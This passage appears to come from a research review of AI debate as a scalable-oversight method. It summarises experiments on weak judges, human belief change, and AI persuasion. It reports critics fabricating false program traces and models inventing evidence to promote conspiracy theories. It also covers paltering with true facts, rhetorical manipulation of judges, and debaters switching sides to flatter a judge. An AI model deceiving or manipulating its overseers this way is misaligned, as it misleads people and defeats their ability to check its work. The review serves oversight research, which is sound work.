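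*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared the two situations on a larger scale, using 128 questions from each of nine sets. In three sets, only the debaters could read an article containing the answer, and a tool checked the passages they quoted. The other six sets covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science. In these, the judge saw the same question as the debaters, and there was no article to quote. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and four models of varying ability judged.

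When the article was hidden from the judges, all but the weakest were more accurate with debate than alone. Judges were more accurate still when they could read the article.

Without a hidden article, debate's advantage over the unaided judge mostly disappeared. On the five sets of text-only questions, debate significantly improved GPT-3.5's accuracy (*p* = 0.037) but not Gemini 1.0 Pro's (*p* = 0.1). It reduced the accuracy of Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, and of Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged debates between copies of itself. On the questions with images, debate made no significant difference.

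Debate still beat consultancy on the text-only questions. But when Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy with debates in which one side defended the answer it would have chosen itself, accuracy on these questions was roughly equal. The judge was much better at noticing when the stronger model had chosen wrongly in these debates than in open consultancy, but also rejected correct choices more often.

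The two kinds of task differ in too many ways for these results to show that debate fails without a quotation checker. When there is no hidden article, there is no checker, but the judge also has everything needed to attempt the question alone. A judge who can already answer most of the questions has less to gain from a debate. Debaters can still make things up, such as a false fact about chemistry, and no tool will flag it. But the judge may already know the correct fact or, on a math question, be able to work through the algebra.

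Debate's large gains on hidden texts seem to have had at least two sources. The debaters gave the judge missing information, and the software verified part of it. Testing the effect of verification separately would require keeping the text hidden while removing the software.

### Critics that judges have to check

A more recent experiment had no quotation checker and still found large gains for some judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 visual puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from examples and applies it to a new grid. One model, the proposer, wrote a solution. Another copy of the same model, the critic, decided whether to agree, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge saw the problem and the whole solution but did not run the programs.

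No debater had to defend an answer it considered wrong. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its own solution without a critic. Elasky and colleagues scored judges on how well they recognised correct and incorrect solutions, weighting the two equally so that a judge could not score well by approving everything. Adding a critic raised this score substantially in three of the five model pairs tested.

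| Stronger model / judge | Task | Gain from the critic (points) | Judge did its own checking, without critic | Judge did its own checking, with critic | Critic rejected a correct solution (% of all debates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% | 0.8% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% | 1.7% |
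| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% | 10.7% |

The last two gains are not statistically significant. The checking rates cover only correct verdicts, so the judges in the last two rows were often right without checking.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the critic is better at classifying solutions than the judge is when it sees the solution alone, and when the judge verifies the critic's statement instead of summarising it as testimony. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken.

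A programming problem about building a tree shows how the critic can help by telling the judge where to look. Without a critic, the judge worked through the problem's examples and one trivial case, found no errors, and approved a faulty program. When the critic argued that the program accepted totals smaller than any tree could have, the judge did not have to trust the claim. It worked out the minimum itself, constructed a test that neither side had mentioned, and found that the program failed.

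The gpt-oss judge did the reverse in another problem. The critic correctly warned that the program gave the wrong answer when the input was zero. The judge drew up a table of results that included a special rule for zero, which was not in the program, and approved the program with 99% confidence. Having the true evidence available did not help, because the judge only appeared to check it.

Elasky and colleagues cannot say which condition matters more, because they tested only five pairs, and both conditions held in the first three and failed in the last two. The pairs that gained were also the most capable. Another model, Claude Opus, measured the checking rates by reading transcripts, and no human had tested how reliable its ratings were. Still, a fall from 82% to 31% is probably too large to be a rating error.

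The gain from adding a critic also depends on how weak the judge is. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the 35B Qwen judge with the 122B version, the gain fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The score with a critic barely changed, but the new judge did much better without one. Simplifying the original judge's instructions had a similar effect, reducing the gain to 7.3 points. The critic was partly making up for a weak judge or poor instructions.

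No software verified what these judges read, but they could see the full program or grid and, at least in principle, check every claim against it. The gains therefore suggest that a judge's own reasoning can replace an automatic check when the material is available and the judge is willing to work through it. They do not show that debate works when the judge cannot check the evidence.

Even then, judges tended to check what the debaters had chosen to show them. In 35% to 70% of the cases where a judge approved a faulty program, the judge had run through only the test cases that the proposer or critic provided. On the puzzles, judges who approved wrong answers nearly always accepted the proposer's rule and then confirmed that the answer followed it. This resembles selective quotation, because each item the judge checks may be sound even though the judge never sees the decisive one.

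### False objections

The final column of the table shows how often the critic rejected a correct solution, which Elasky and colleagues call a fabricated objection. This happened in 0.8% to 1.7% of debates on the puzzles and 3.0% to 10.7% on code. The label also covers some honest mistakes, but in 65% to 85% of the code cases that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, the critic supported its objection with a false account of what the program did.

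Wrong objections can occur in only a few percent of debates and still be a large share of all objections. The smallest Qwen critic objected in 32.6% of its debates, and about a third of those objections were to correct programs. For the other two code critics, about 16% of objections were to correct programs. The puzzle critics made only one and two wrong objections, so their rates are too uncertain to compare with each other.

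The larger Qwen critic rejected about 73% of faulty programs and 5% of correct ones, so its objection should multiply the odds that a program is faulty by about 15 (the likelihood ratio). The smaller critic rejected 63% of faulty programs and 16% of correct ones, for a ratio of about 4. A judge who cannot check the critics' objections should give much less weight to those from the smaller critic, but would need to know these rates to do so.

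Elasky and colleagues think false objections were more common on code because they are easier to make convincing there. A puzzle comes with several solved examples, and an invented rule will usually conflict with one of them. A false trace of a program, which lists the value of each variable at each step, looks much like a true one to a reader who does not run the program. In one case, the critic left out a line that reduced a counter and concluded that a correct program would fail. When the proposer pointed out the missing line, the critic repeated the same trace.

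Such exchanges changed few verdicts. In the three pairs that benefited from a critic, judges gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether or not they saw anything after the critic's opening statement. Kenton and colleagues also found that three rounds of debate were no better than one, and Khan and colleagues found that extra rounds did not help their AI judges. These results are discouraging if we hope that cross-examination will expose inventions. But in the experiments with hidden texts, the software had already exposed the most obvious inventions before the opponent could reply.

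Elasky and colleagues' critics also had little reason to lie. Under their instructions, both sides could win, and a critic would lose if it rejected a solution the judge found correct. A critic that gains whenever the proposer loses has a stronger incentive to invent a fault, as the critic did in the 2026 training experiment with a weakened judge.

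## Do judges with prior beliefs change their minds in AI debates?

The judges in the story experiments had no opinion about Teena or Tangier before the debate. Two later experiments recruited people who already held beliefs about the subject, and asked for their answers before and after the debate. In both, debate moved human judges towards the truth on average. But most judges who began with a wrong answer kept it, and none of them could look up what the debaters had said.

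### Two kinds of prior belief

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 Americans to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The 121 claims came from a collection that experts had checked against scientific papers. One was that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks, and another was that infected people who don't feel ill may carry as much virus as those with symptoms.

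In each debate, one copy of GPT-4o argued that a claim was true and another argued that it was false. They debated for three rounds, and the judge could question either copy after each one. In each consultancy, a single copy defended a randomly assigned answer. The researchers analysed 448 sessions of each kind.

Carro and colleagues ran five human experiments, with 507 participants in total, on scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about. Participants first chose between two general statements, such as that humans have built aircraft that can fly faster than sound, or that they have not managed to do so reliably. The researchers kept the number of participants on each side roughly equal. Participants then chose between two narrower statements. For supersonic aircraft, one was that the United States held back an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights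 in the 1970s. The other was that the government paid for exploratory research and then gave up on the idea, which fits the false belief that such aircraft never worked.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the narrower statements, with three turns each of up to 100 words. Each participant judged only one debate, while the judges in Rahman and colleagues' study completed almost nine on average.

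The COVID-19 judges' general beliefs had surprisingly little effect on their first answers. Before hearing any arguments, sceptics were right about 61% of the claims and mainstream judges about 64%. In Carro and colleagues' debate condition, participants whose general belief was true were right 62% of the time before the debate, while those whose general belief was false were right only 20% of the time. Their experiment is therefore the better test of whether debate can overcome a false prior, although its participants probably cared less about their subject.

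### Who changed their minds

The table shows how often human judges were right before and after each kind of session.

| Judges | Debate, before → after (%) | Consultancy, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, mainstream views | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 56.0 |
| COVID-19, sceptical views | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |
| COVID-19, all | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |
| Science, true general belief | 61.7 → 70.2 | 60.4 → 58.3 |
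| Science, false general belief | 20.0 → 44.4 | 37.5 → 34.4 |
| Science, all | 41.3 → 57.6 | 51.3 → 48.8 |

Rahman and colleagues found that debate improved accuracy by about 7 percentage points for both mainstream and sceptical judges. They emphasise that debate's advantage over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges (15.2 points) than for sceptics (4.7 points). This difference arose because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. The 4.7-point advantage was not statistically significant (the text gives *p* = 0.2, although a figure caption gives *p* < 0.01, which is hard to reconcile with about 220 sessions per condition). A test of whether debate's advantage differed between the groups was also inconclusive (*p* = 0.13).

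In Carro and colleagues' main debate condition, 23 of the 92 judges changed their answer, 19 of them to the correct one. Random changes would also have raised the group's accuracy, because 54 judges had started out wrong and 38 right, but only about 14 of the 23 changes would have been corrections. The debates therefore seem to have given the judges some real information.

Still, 57.6% accuracy is not much better than guessing, and a sample of 92 is too small to rule out luck. Adding another 232 people, who judged the same kind of debate before joining a group discussion, strengthens the evidence. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, with 58 people switching from the wrong answer to the right one and 25 switching from right to wrong.

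People with a false general belief improved most, but they also had the most room to improve, and fewer than half were right after the debate. The accuracy gap between them and people with the true belief shrank from 42 points to 26, so the debate reduced the influence of the prior without removing it. Neither group's change was statistically significant on its own after correcting for the number of tests.

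Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate on one question helps people answer a related one. For example, a judge might read the debate about US policy on supersonic flight and then answer a question about an accident in 2000. The true answer was that the accident involved a commercial flight, and the false one was that it involved a test flight. If the debate had convinced the judge that supersonic airliners existed, the second question should have been easier.

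In this condition, 50.6% of the 89 judges were right about the first question before the debate, and 58.4% were right about the related question afterwards. The later figure was not significantly better than chance (95% confidence interval 49% to 67%). Carro and colleagues take the similar final accuracy in their two debate conditions as a sign that the benefit carries over. But the difference between the conditions is uncertain by about 14 points in either direction, so there could still be a large loss. People who already had the true general belief did slightly worse on the related question.

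### What a single adviser did

Carro and colleagues' judges switched answers in 42.5% of consultancies, compared with 25% of debates in the main condition. The consultancy switches did not make judges more accurate, since slightly more were from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

Rahman and colleagues' consultancy figures imply that judges ended up agreeing with the consultant 84% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, the judge abandoned that answer about half the time. Mainstream judges did so more often (61%) than sceptics (39%), which largely explains why consultancy hurt the mainstream judges.

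In one consultancy, a sceptical judge was 75% confident in the true claim that air conditioning had carried droplets containing the virus. The consultant, who had to argue that this was false, mentioned a study of an outbreak in a restaurant in Guangzhou but said that the direction of the airflow had spread the virus, "not the air conditioning itself". The judge asked whether air conditioners recirculate air that can contain the virus. The consultant agreed that they recirculate air but said this didn't mean they spread infectious droplets. The judge ended up 100% confident in the wrong answer and remarked that "the spread of covid was over rated". In a debate, an opponent could have pointed out that the air conditioning was what moved the air in the restaurant.

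Having an opponent in debate helped mainstream judges mainly by keeping them from abandoning correct answers. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. They switched from wrong to right in about 15.5% of sessions in both formats, so debate did not lead them to correct more wrong answers. Sceptics switched from right to wrong in about 11% of debates and 15% of consultancies, and their overall pattern of changes did not differ significantly between the two.

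Some of debate's advantage may come from differences between the judges. Rahman and colleagues ran all the consultancies first and then invited 51 of the 68 judges back for the debates, choosing those who had engaged most thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debates therefore had more careful and more experienced judges. Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by using different people in each condition, but their groups were small, so the difference of about 9 points in final accuracy between debate and consultancy could easily be due to chance.

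Judges switched less often in debates, which fits the earlier calculations, where evidence from two opposing sides often cancels out and leaves the judge with their prior belief. But when judges did switch after a debate, they usually moved towards the truth.

### Confidence before and after

The more confident judges were in a wrong answer, the less likely a debate was to change it. In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate corrected 61.5% of initially wrong judges whose confidence was below 40 on a 0-to-100 scale, 50% of those in the middle, and 33.3% of those above 70. A rational person with a strong prior also needs stronger evidence to change their mind, so this doesn't show that the confident judges were biased. But it limits how well debate can correct firmly held mistakes. In the most confident group, consultancy corrected a larger share of wrong answers (41.9%) than debate did, although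 the difference was not statistically significant.

At every level of confidence, judges who started with the correct answer were less likely to abandon it in debate than in consultancy. The difference was largest among those who were unsure, who switched to the wrong answer in 11.8% of debates and 40.7% of consultancies.

Carro and colleagues found a weaker pattern in the same direction. People with low initial confidence gained about 4 points more from debate than people with high confidence, but the difference was not significant.

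Rahman and colleagues also used the Brier score to measure whether judges' confidence matched their accuracy. The score is the average squared difference between a judge's confidence, as a fraction, and the result, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. A judge who is 90% confident and wrong scores 0.81, while one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Debate improved the average score from 0.272 to 0.231 (lower is better), while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. After consultancy, judges would have scored better by claiming 50% confidence every time. Mainstream judges who began and ended with the wrong answer became 20 points more confident after consultancy, compared with 9.9 points after debate. Judges were still overconfident after debate, especially when they claimed to be more than 80% sure.

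In Carro and colleagues' experiment, consultancy raised average confidence from 57 to 73 even though accuracy fell slightly. Debate raised it less, from 58 to 68, while accuracy improved. Confident verdicts after a debate were also more often right, with 75% accuracy among those with confidence of at least 85, compared with 61% across all the verdicts in this analysis. Someone training an AI system on the verdicts could keep only these confident ones, but would discard nearly three-quarters of the data.

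### Several judges instead of one

Carro and colleagues also tested whether groups judge better than individuals. After collecting the data, they formed 72 groups of three from people who had separately judged the same debate, and counted each group's majority answer. The members never met. Majority accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to votes from more confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest final figure for human judges in the study.

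Debate was responsible for most of this gain. The individual members of these groups improved by 13 points, and majority voting turned that into a gain of 19. If three judges make independent errors and each is right with probability *p*, their majority is right with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³

This gives 0.65 for *p* = 0.6, so the group does better than its members, but 0.44 for *p* = 0.46, so it does worse. Voting therefore made the groups look worse before the debate and better after it.

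It also can't make up for a mistake that judges share. In groups where most members held the false general belief, majority accuracy rose from 19.4% to 41.7%, or 44.4% with weighted votes. The theoretical case for juries depends on judges making different errors, but these judges tended to make the same one.

Judges became more confident after discussing a debate, but not significantly more accurate. After judging a debate alone, 127 people discussed it online with small groups of other judges for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the chat and 62.2% after it, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another condition, 105 people each discussed the debate with two AI models, one arguing for each statement. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the change was not significant, and confidence again rose by about 5 points.

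### AI judges with assigned beliefs

AI models often already know the facts in these debates, so Carro and colleagues instructed them to hold either the true or the false general belief. The table shows how often each model picked the correct specific statement before and after a debate.

| AI judge | True belief, before → after (%) | False belief, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4 → 93.4 | 13.1 → 8.1 |
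| GPT-5.2 | 86.4 → 99.5 | 16.7 → 5.6 |
| GPT-4o | 89.9 → 95.0 | 17.7 → 26.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0 → 100 | 6.1 → 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 3.5 → 20.2 |

Debate made two of the five models less accurate when they had the false belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved most, but it still chose the wrong statement four times out of five. People who started with a false belief were right 44% of the time after a debate.

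Smaller models with downloadable weights did worse. With the false belief, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 44.7% to 13.5%, and its confidence rose. The order of the arguments also strongly affected these models. With no assigned belief, Gemma-3-4B was right in 67.7% of debates when the correct side's argument came first and 27.3% when it came second.

These results may reflect how models follow instructions more than how they revise beliefs. Carro and colleagues told each judge to respond "authentically" from its assigned perspective, but also allowed it to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. They acknowledge that a model might see these instructions as conflicting. A model that keeps defending a false belief may just be following the instruction to play its assigned role.

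When the five models in the table had no assigned belief, they were right 85% to 93% of the time before the debate, which left little room for improvement. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but the drop was not quite statistically significant.

Rahman and colleagues got a more encouraging result by giving GPT-4o the personal details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human judges. These simulated judges were right in up to 78.5% of debates, compared with 70.1% for the people and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. But the personas' general beliefs rarely implied a verdict on the specific claim under debate, so they conflicted less with the model's knowledge. The simulated judges also had extra instructions on assessing evidence, which could explain part of their advantage. They agreed with the people they imitated in only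 66% of debates, so they are a poor guide to how a particular person would judge.

Panels of AI judges could be less accurate than their members. When Carro and colleagues required three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree on a verdict, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion. Judges in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time, compared with 5% for those in the majority. Seven-judge panels that mixed models and personas and did not have to reach agreement improved from 58.3% to 64.3%.

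### When judges expect the AI to be right

The consultants in these experiments were wrong about half the time, but people who supervise a capable AI system will usually expect it to be right. Recchia and colleagues studied this situation by telling participants that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

In the first experiment, 192 people answered questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from the invented language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers, and participants could chat with a model that was right 75% of the time on its own. Someone who knew only this figure should start with 3 to 1 odds in favour of the model's answer and reject it only if the evidence against it has a likelihood ratio above 3.

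Recchia and colleagues report that participants who only chatted with the model were right 69% of the time, less often than if they had copied its answers. The other participants first read arguments the model had written for both answers, a kind of debate with one turn per side. They were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

Seeing both arguments helped people when the model was wrong. Their overall accuracy did not improve, partly because the model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions. An improvement of 10 points on those questions would raise overall accuracy by 2.5 points, and a small loss on the other questions could cancel it out. But a supervisor may care much more about catching the model's errors than about average accuracy, so the benefit could still matter.

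Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and others, in which people working with a model did better than people or models alone. On general-knowledge questions, participants who answered correctly sent the model fewer messages on average (4.5) than those who answered incorrectly (5.6). Recchia and colleagues suspect that many people answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest. This strategy works while people know things the model doesn't, but it gives them no way to find the model's mistakes on other questions.

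In their main experiment, 106 British freelancers could check GPT-4's answers online. Over several weeks, each worked through 48 questions on the same four subjects, reading GPT-4's answer and then researching the question. Half also received research questions from GPT-4, meant to help them test its claims, but these gave no overall advantage. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

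Recchia and colleagues see confirmation bias as a likely cause, since people who expect an answer to be right may look for support and overlook objections. Lack of expertise could have a similar effect, because someone who knows little about surgery may find a page that seems to support the answer and miss the detail that makes it wrong. Neither experiment included an opponent who could point out that detail, and the researchers say they can conclude little from their results about debates with several turns.

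### What the judges could check

| Experiment | What the AI systems could draw on | What the judge could check |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | A set of reliable and unreliable web pages | No access to the pages |
| Carro and colleagues | The models' own knowledge, with no sources supplied | Nothing, since participants had to avoid outside sources |
| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | The model's own knowledge | The model's replies to further questions |
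| Recchia and colleagues, main experiment | A written answer from GPT-4 | Anything they could find online |

Rahman and colleagues built their set of web pages from search results, using GPT-4o to expand the search engine's short extracts. Debaters could highlight evidence and attach a web address, but no software compared their statements with the original pages. The researchers told debaters that winning was the main goal, "not absolute honesty".

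In one consultancy, unverified descriptions of two studies were enough to persuade an AI judge to accept a false answer. The claim that men had been less likely than women to take precautions against the virus was true. The consultant said that a study in the *Journal of Health Psychology* and a survey by the American Psychological Association had found otherwise, but gave no links. When the judge asked for details, the consultant said that the study had more than 2,000 participants and the survey more than 3,000. The judge then asked about other factors that might explain the findings, and the consultant said that the researchers had accounted for them. The judge could not tell from the conversation whether either study existed.

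Having an opponent doesn't always solve this problem. One debate was about the claim that men often have higher levels of antibodies than women after exposure to COVID-19, which the fact-checkers had marked as false. The debater defending the claim cited a British study in which 43% of male donors had plasma rich in antibodies, compared with 29% of female donors. The opponent conceded that men may produce more at first, but argued that women's antibodies last longer. The judge had leaned towards "false", the correct answer, but switched, writing that the debater defending the claim "wins hands down". This was a reasonable verdict on the arguments, and may be a sign that the claim was too vague to have a clear answer.

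In Carro and colleagues' debates, the false side had to maintain its general position even when it contradicted what the model had learned. In the debate on supersonic flight, one debater described Concorde's commercial service, while the other insisted that the US could not have banned "something that doesn't functionally exist". Neither offered a source, but a judge who remembered Concorde had a good reason to believe the first debater. Even people who know little about a subject may recognise a few facts, and this could be one way truth gained an advantage without a formal check.

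The three studies show that people can learn from arguments they cannot check, but they did not test whether people would learn less if they suspected that the arguments contained invented evidence. None of the studies varied how easily the AI systems could fake evidence, or compared judges who had heard a warning about invented evidence with judges who had not. Their findings therefore need not conflict with the deepfake experiments, in which people who heard about fakes became less willing to believe genuine recordings.

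The consultancy results suggest that many judges were not very suspicious. In the COVID-19 study, people abandoned correct answers about half the time when a consultant argued against them, although in theory a judge should ignore whatever a consultant cannot back up. This fits the earlier finding that people rarely question whether text is authentic unless something prompts them to. A warning that made judges more suspicious might protect them from consultants who argue for false answers, but it might also stop an honest debater from correcting them.

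Truth may also have had an advantage because of the models used as debaters. Carro and colleagues note that these models had been trained to be truthful, and they added the rule about keeping to a general position partly because the two sides might otherwise have drifted towards agreement. A model trained to win debates could be much better at defending a false answer, and would have more incentive to support it with invented studies.

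## How do AI systems persuade people who cannot check them?

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested a single AI speaker that had permission to lie. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A language model then argued for or against the theory, and participants rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classed about 91% of the theories as false, so a model arguing for one was nearly always misleading the participant.

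One participant was 49% confident that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour. GPT-4o agreed and supplied false evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%. After a second conversation corrected the false claims, the participant's confidence fell to 10%.

The table shows the average change in belief and, for when the model argued for a theory, how many of its claims the fact-check rated false.

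| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

When the models could lie, neither promoting the theories nor debunking them was consistently more effective. GPT-4o changed belief about equally in both directions, with or without its safeguards. Claude was somewhat better at promoting the theories, and Gemini at debunking them. A fourth, newer model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to mislead. When told to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations, and belief fell by 14 points on average.

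Participants also preferred the misleading model. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments as stronger than the debunking model's (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5) and said it gave them more new information. AI judges may not naturally favour the truth either. In Carro and colleagues' panels of similar AI judges, a correct minority gave in to the majority more often than a mistaken minority did.

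Some results do favour the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Corrections also worked. After a second conversation rebutted the false claims, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started, whereas people who learned that a video was a deepfake often kept using what it had shown them. But Costello and colleagues also told participants that the first conversation had misled them. A debate judge hears each side accuse the other and gets no such announcement.

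People were more careful about what they would say in public. The share of people who would post in support of the theory fell by 24 percentage points after a debunking conversation. Misleading conversations raised it by at most 9 points, and none of the increases was statistically significant.

### Misleading people with accurate claims

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its effect when promoting conspiracy theories fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, but it debunked them about as well as before.

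The instruction reduced the model's persuasiveness in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote a theory, it did not, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it listed accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations, which by a rough calculation account for nearly half of the reduction. In the rest, the model argued for the theory but had 64% of the standard version's effect.

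Costello and colleagues describe what remained as paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. A model can stress suggestive facts, leave out context, or put two true claims side by side to imply something false. The debater in the Tangier story did much the same with a verified quotation. A fact-checker who examines one claim at a time will find little to object to.

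The 64% figure may overstate how persuasive accurate claims can be. The model probably refused most often when a theory had the least evidence to support it, which would leave the easier cases in the comparison. Also, about 6% of its claims were still false.

### More claims, true or false

Other experiments suggest that models persuade mainly by producing a lot of information. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with 19 models. Each additional checkable claim was associated with an opinion shift about 0.3 points larger. Models told to offer facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible.

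Those instructions also made the models less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% with other instructions to 62%. This could be because false claims are more persuasive than true ones, or because a model pressed for more facts gets more of them wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues found some support for the second explanation. After controlling for the total number of claims, they found that conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive. They also told one model to use fabricated information, and its persuasiveness did not change significantly (it fell by 0.7 points). That was a weak test, however, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points.

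*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including champion debaters, in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and researched them in advance. When the researchers made the AI write about as slowly and briefly as a person, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it.

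The listeners were very poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a speaker had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the speaker's claims that were inaccurate. Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equally large changes of opinion.

Debates with word limits restrict an AI's ability to persuade by saying more. In the 2026 experiments, an unrestricted AI wrote roughly 1,900 words per conversation, and a slowed-down one wrote about 350. A debater with three rounds of 150 words has 450, and its opponent can use the same allowance to respond. But a word limit doesn't help the judge tell a false claim from a true one.

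### Rhetoric when nobody may invent facts

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested how persuasive style can be in a debate without fabrication in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They used four detective stories with known solutions. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both were instructed to interpret the story's evidence as they liked but to invent nothing. The debaters described the case, argued, and rebutted each other.

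Liu and colleagues then rewrote one side's arguments using one of four techniques:

- Anchoring: organising the whole argument around facts that the debater had stated at the start.
- Verbosity: adding more words and detail than the argument needed.
- Jargon: using legal or forensic terms that added nothing.
- Fallacy: relying repeatedly on one kind of faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.

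The other side's text stayed the same. Each of 369 people read one debate, either rewritten or original, and earned a bonus for naming the culprit.

On average, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but with only about 75 judges per technique, none was statistically significant. The verbose versions also included an extra supporting reason, so part of their effect may have come from judges being reasonably persuaded by that reason.

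Rhetorical techniques seem to have helped only the second speaker. Judges sided with the first speaker in 71% of the original debates and in 67% of debates where the first speaker used a technique. When the second speaker used one, that speaker's share of verdicts rose from 29% to 50%. Only 72 people judged the original debates, so the difference between first and second speakers may be partly due to chance.

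Liu and colleagues also screened the rewritten debates. They showed each one to six AI judges and kept it only if at least one judge moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of text that had already worked on an AI judge, and ordinary jargon or padding might have less effect. But training against an AI judge also selects text that works on it, so the screened debates may resemble what a trained debater would write.

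Judges were right only about 51% of the time, with or without the manipulation. The techniques helped the true side as often as the false one, so they had little effect on overall accuracy. But judges who are nearly guessing are easy to sway toward either side, just as party loyalty matters most when the evidence is weak. On every question, a debater in training would use whatever persuades the judge, even when defending the wrong answer.

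Judges who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for judges who gave other reasons. In a story about a stolen necklace, where heel marks in the carpet pointed to the culprit, 85% of the judges who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 25% of the others. Many of the others noticed a colonel's large pockets, which would have made it easy for him to hide the necklace. Nearly all the physical-evidence explanations came from this story and one other, and in the other story the judges who gave them did slightly worse than the rest. The benefit may therefore depend on whether the decisive clue is physical.

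Relying on physical evidence did not protect judges from rhetoric. In manipulated debates, 69% of the judges who relied on physical evidence sided with the manipulated side, compared with 62% of all the judges who explained their verdict. A persuasive debater can point to physical evidence and interpret it wrongly. A verdict for the manipulated side could still be correct, because that side accused the real culprit half the time.

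Judges who noticed the manipulation were no more accurate than other judges. About 30% of judges correctly said which side was more biased, and they chose that side less often than the others did (48% against 63%). Discounting a manipulative speaker is a mistake when that speaker is right, so this resembles the general doubt that warnings about deepfakes produce. The researchers asked about bias after the verdict, so some judges may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

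Accuracy varied more with speaking order. Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, and every version of a story kept the same speaking order, so the gap could be due to two of the stories being easier to judge.

### Choosing the side the judge prefers

If a debater can choose its answer, it can also persuade by agreeing with the judge. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do this. They first asked four models for their views on questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas, and kept the 145 on which each model answered consistently. In one question, a scientist realises that the military will probably use an invention for mass destruction and must decide whether to continue.

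The researchers then told each model that its goal was to convince a judge, described a judge whose character suggested a view opposite to the model's own, and let the model choose a side. All four models often abandoned their own view for the judge's likely view, but they rarely changed sides when they knew nothing about the judge. Two of the models switched less often when they expected an opponent, but the other two switched more often, so expecting a debate did not reliably discourage switching.

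No training was necessary to produce this behaviour. An instruction to persuade and a description of the judge were enough.

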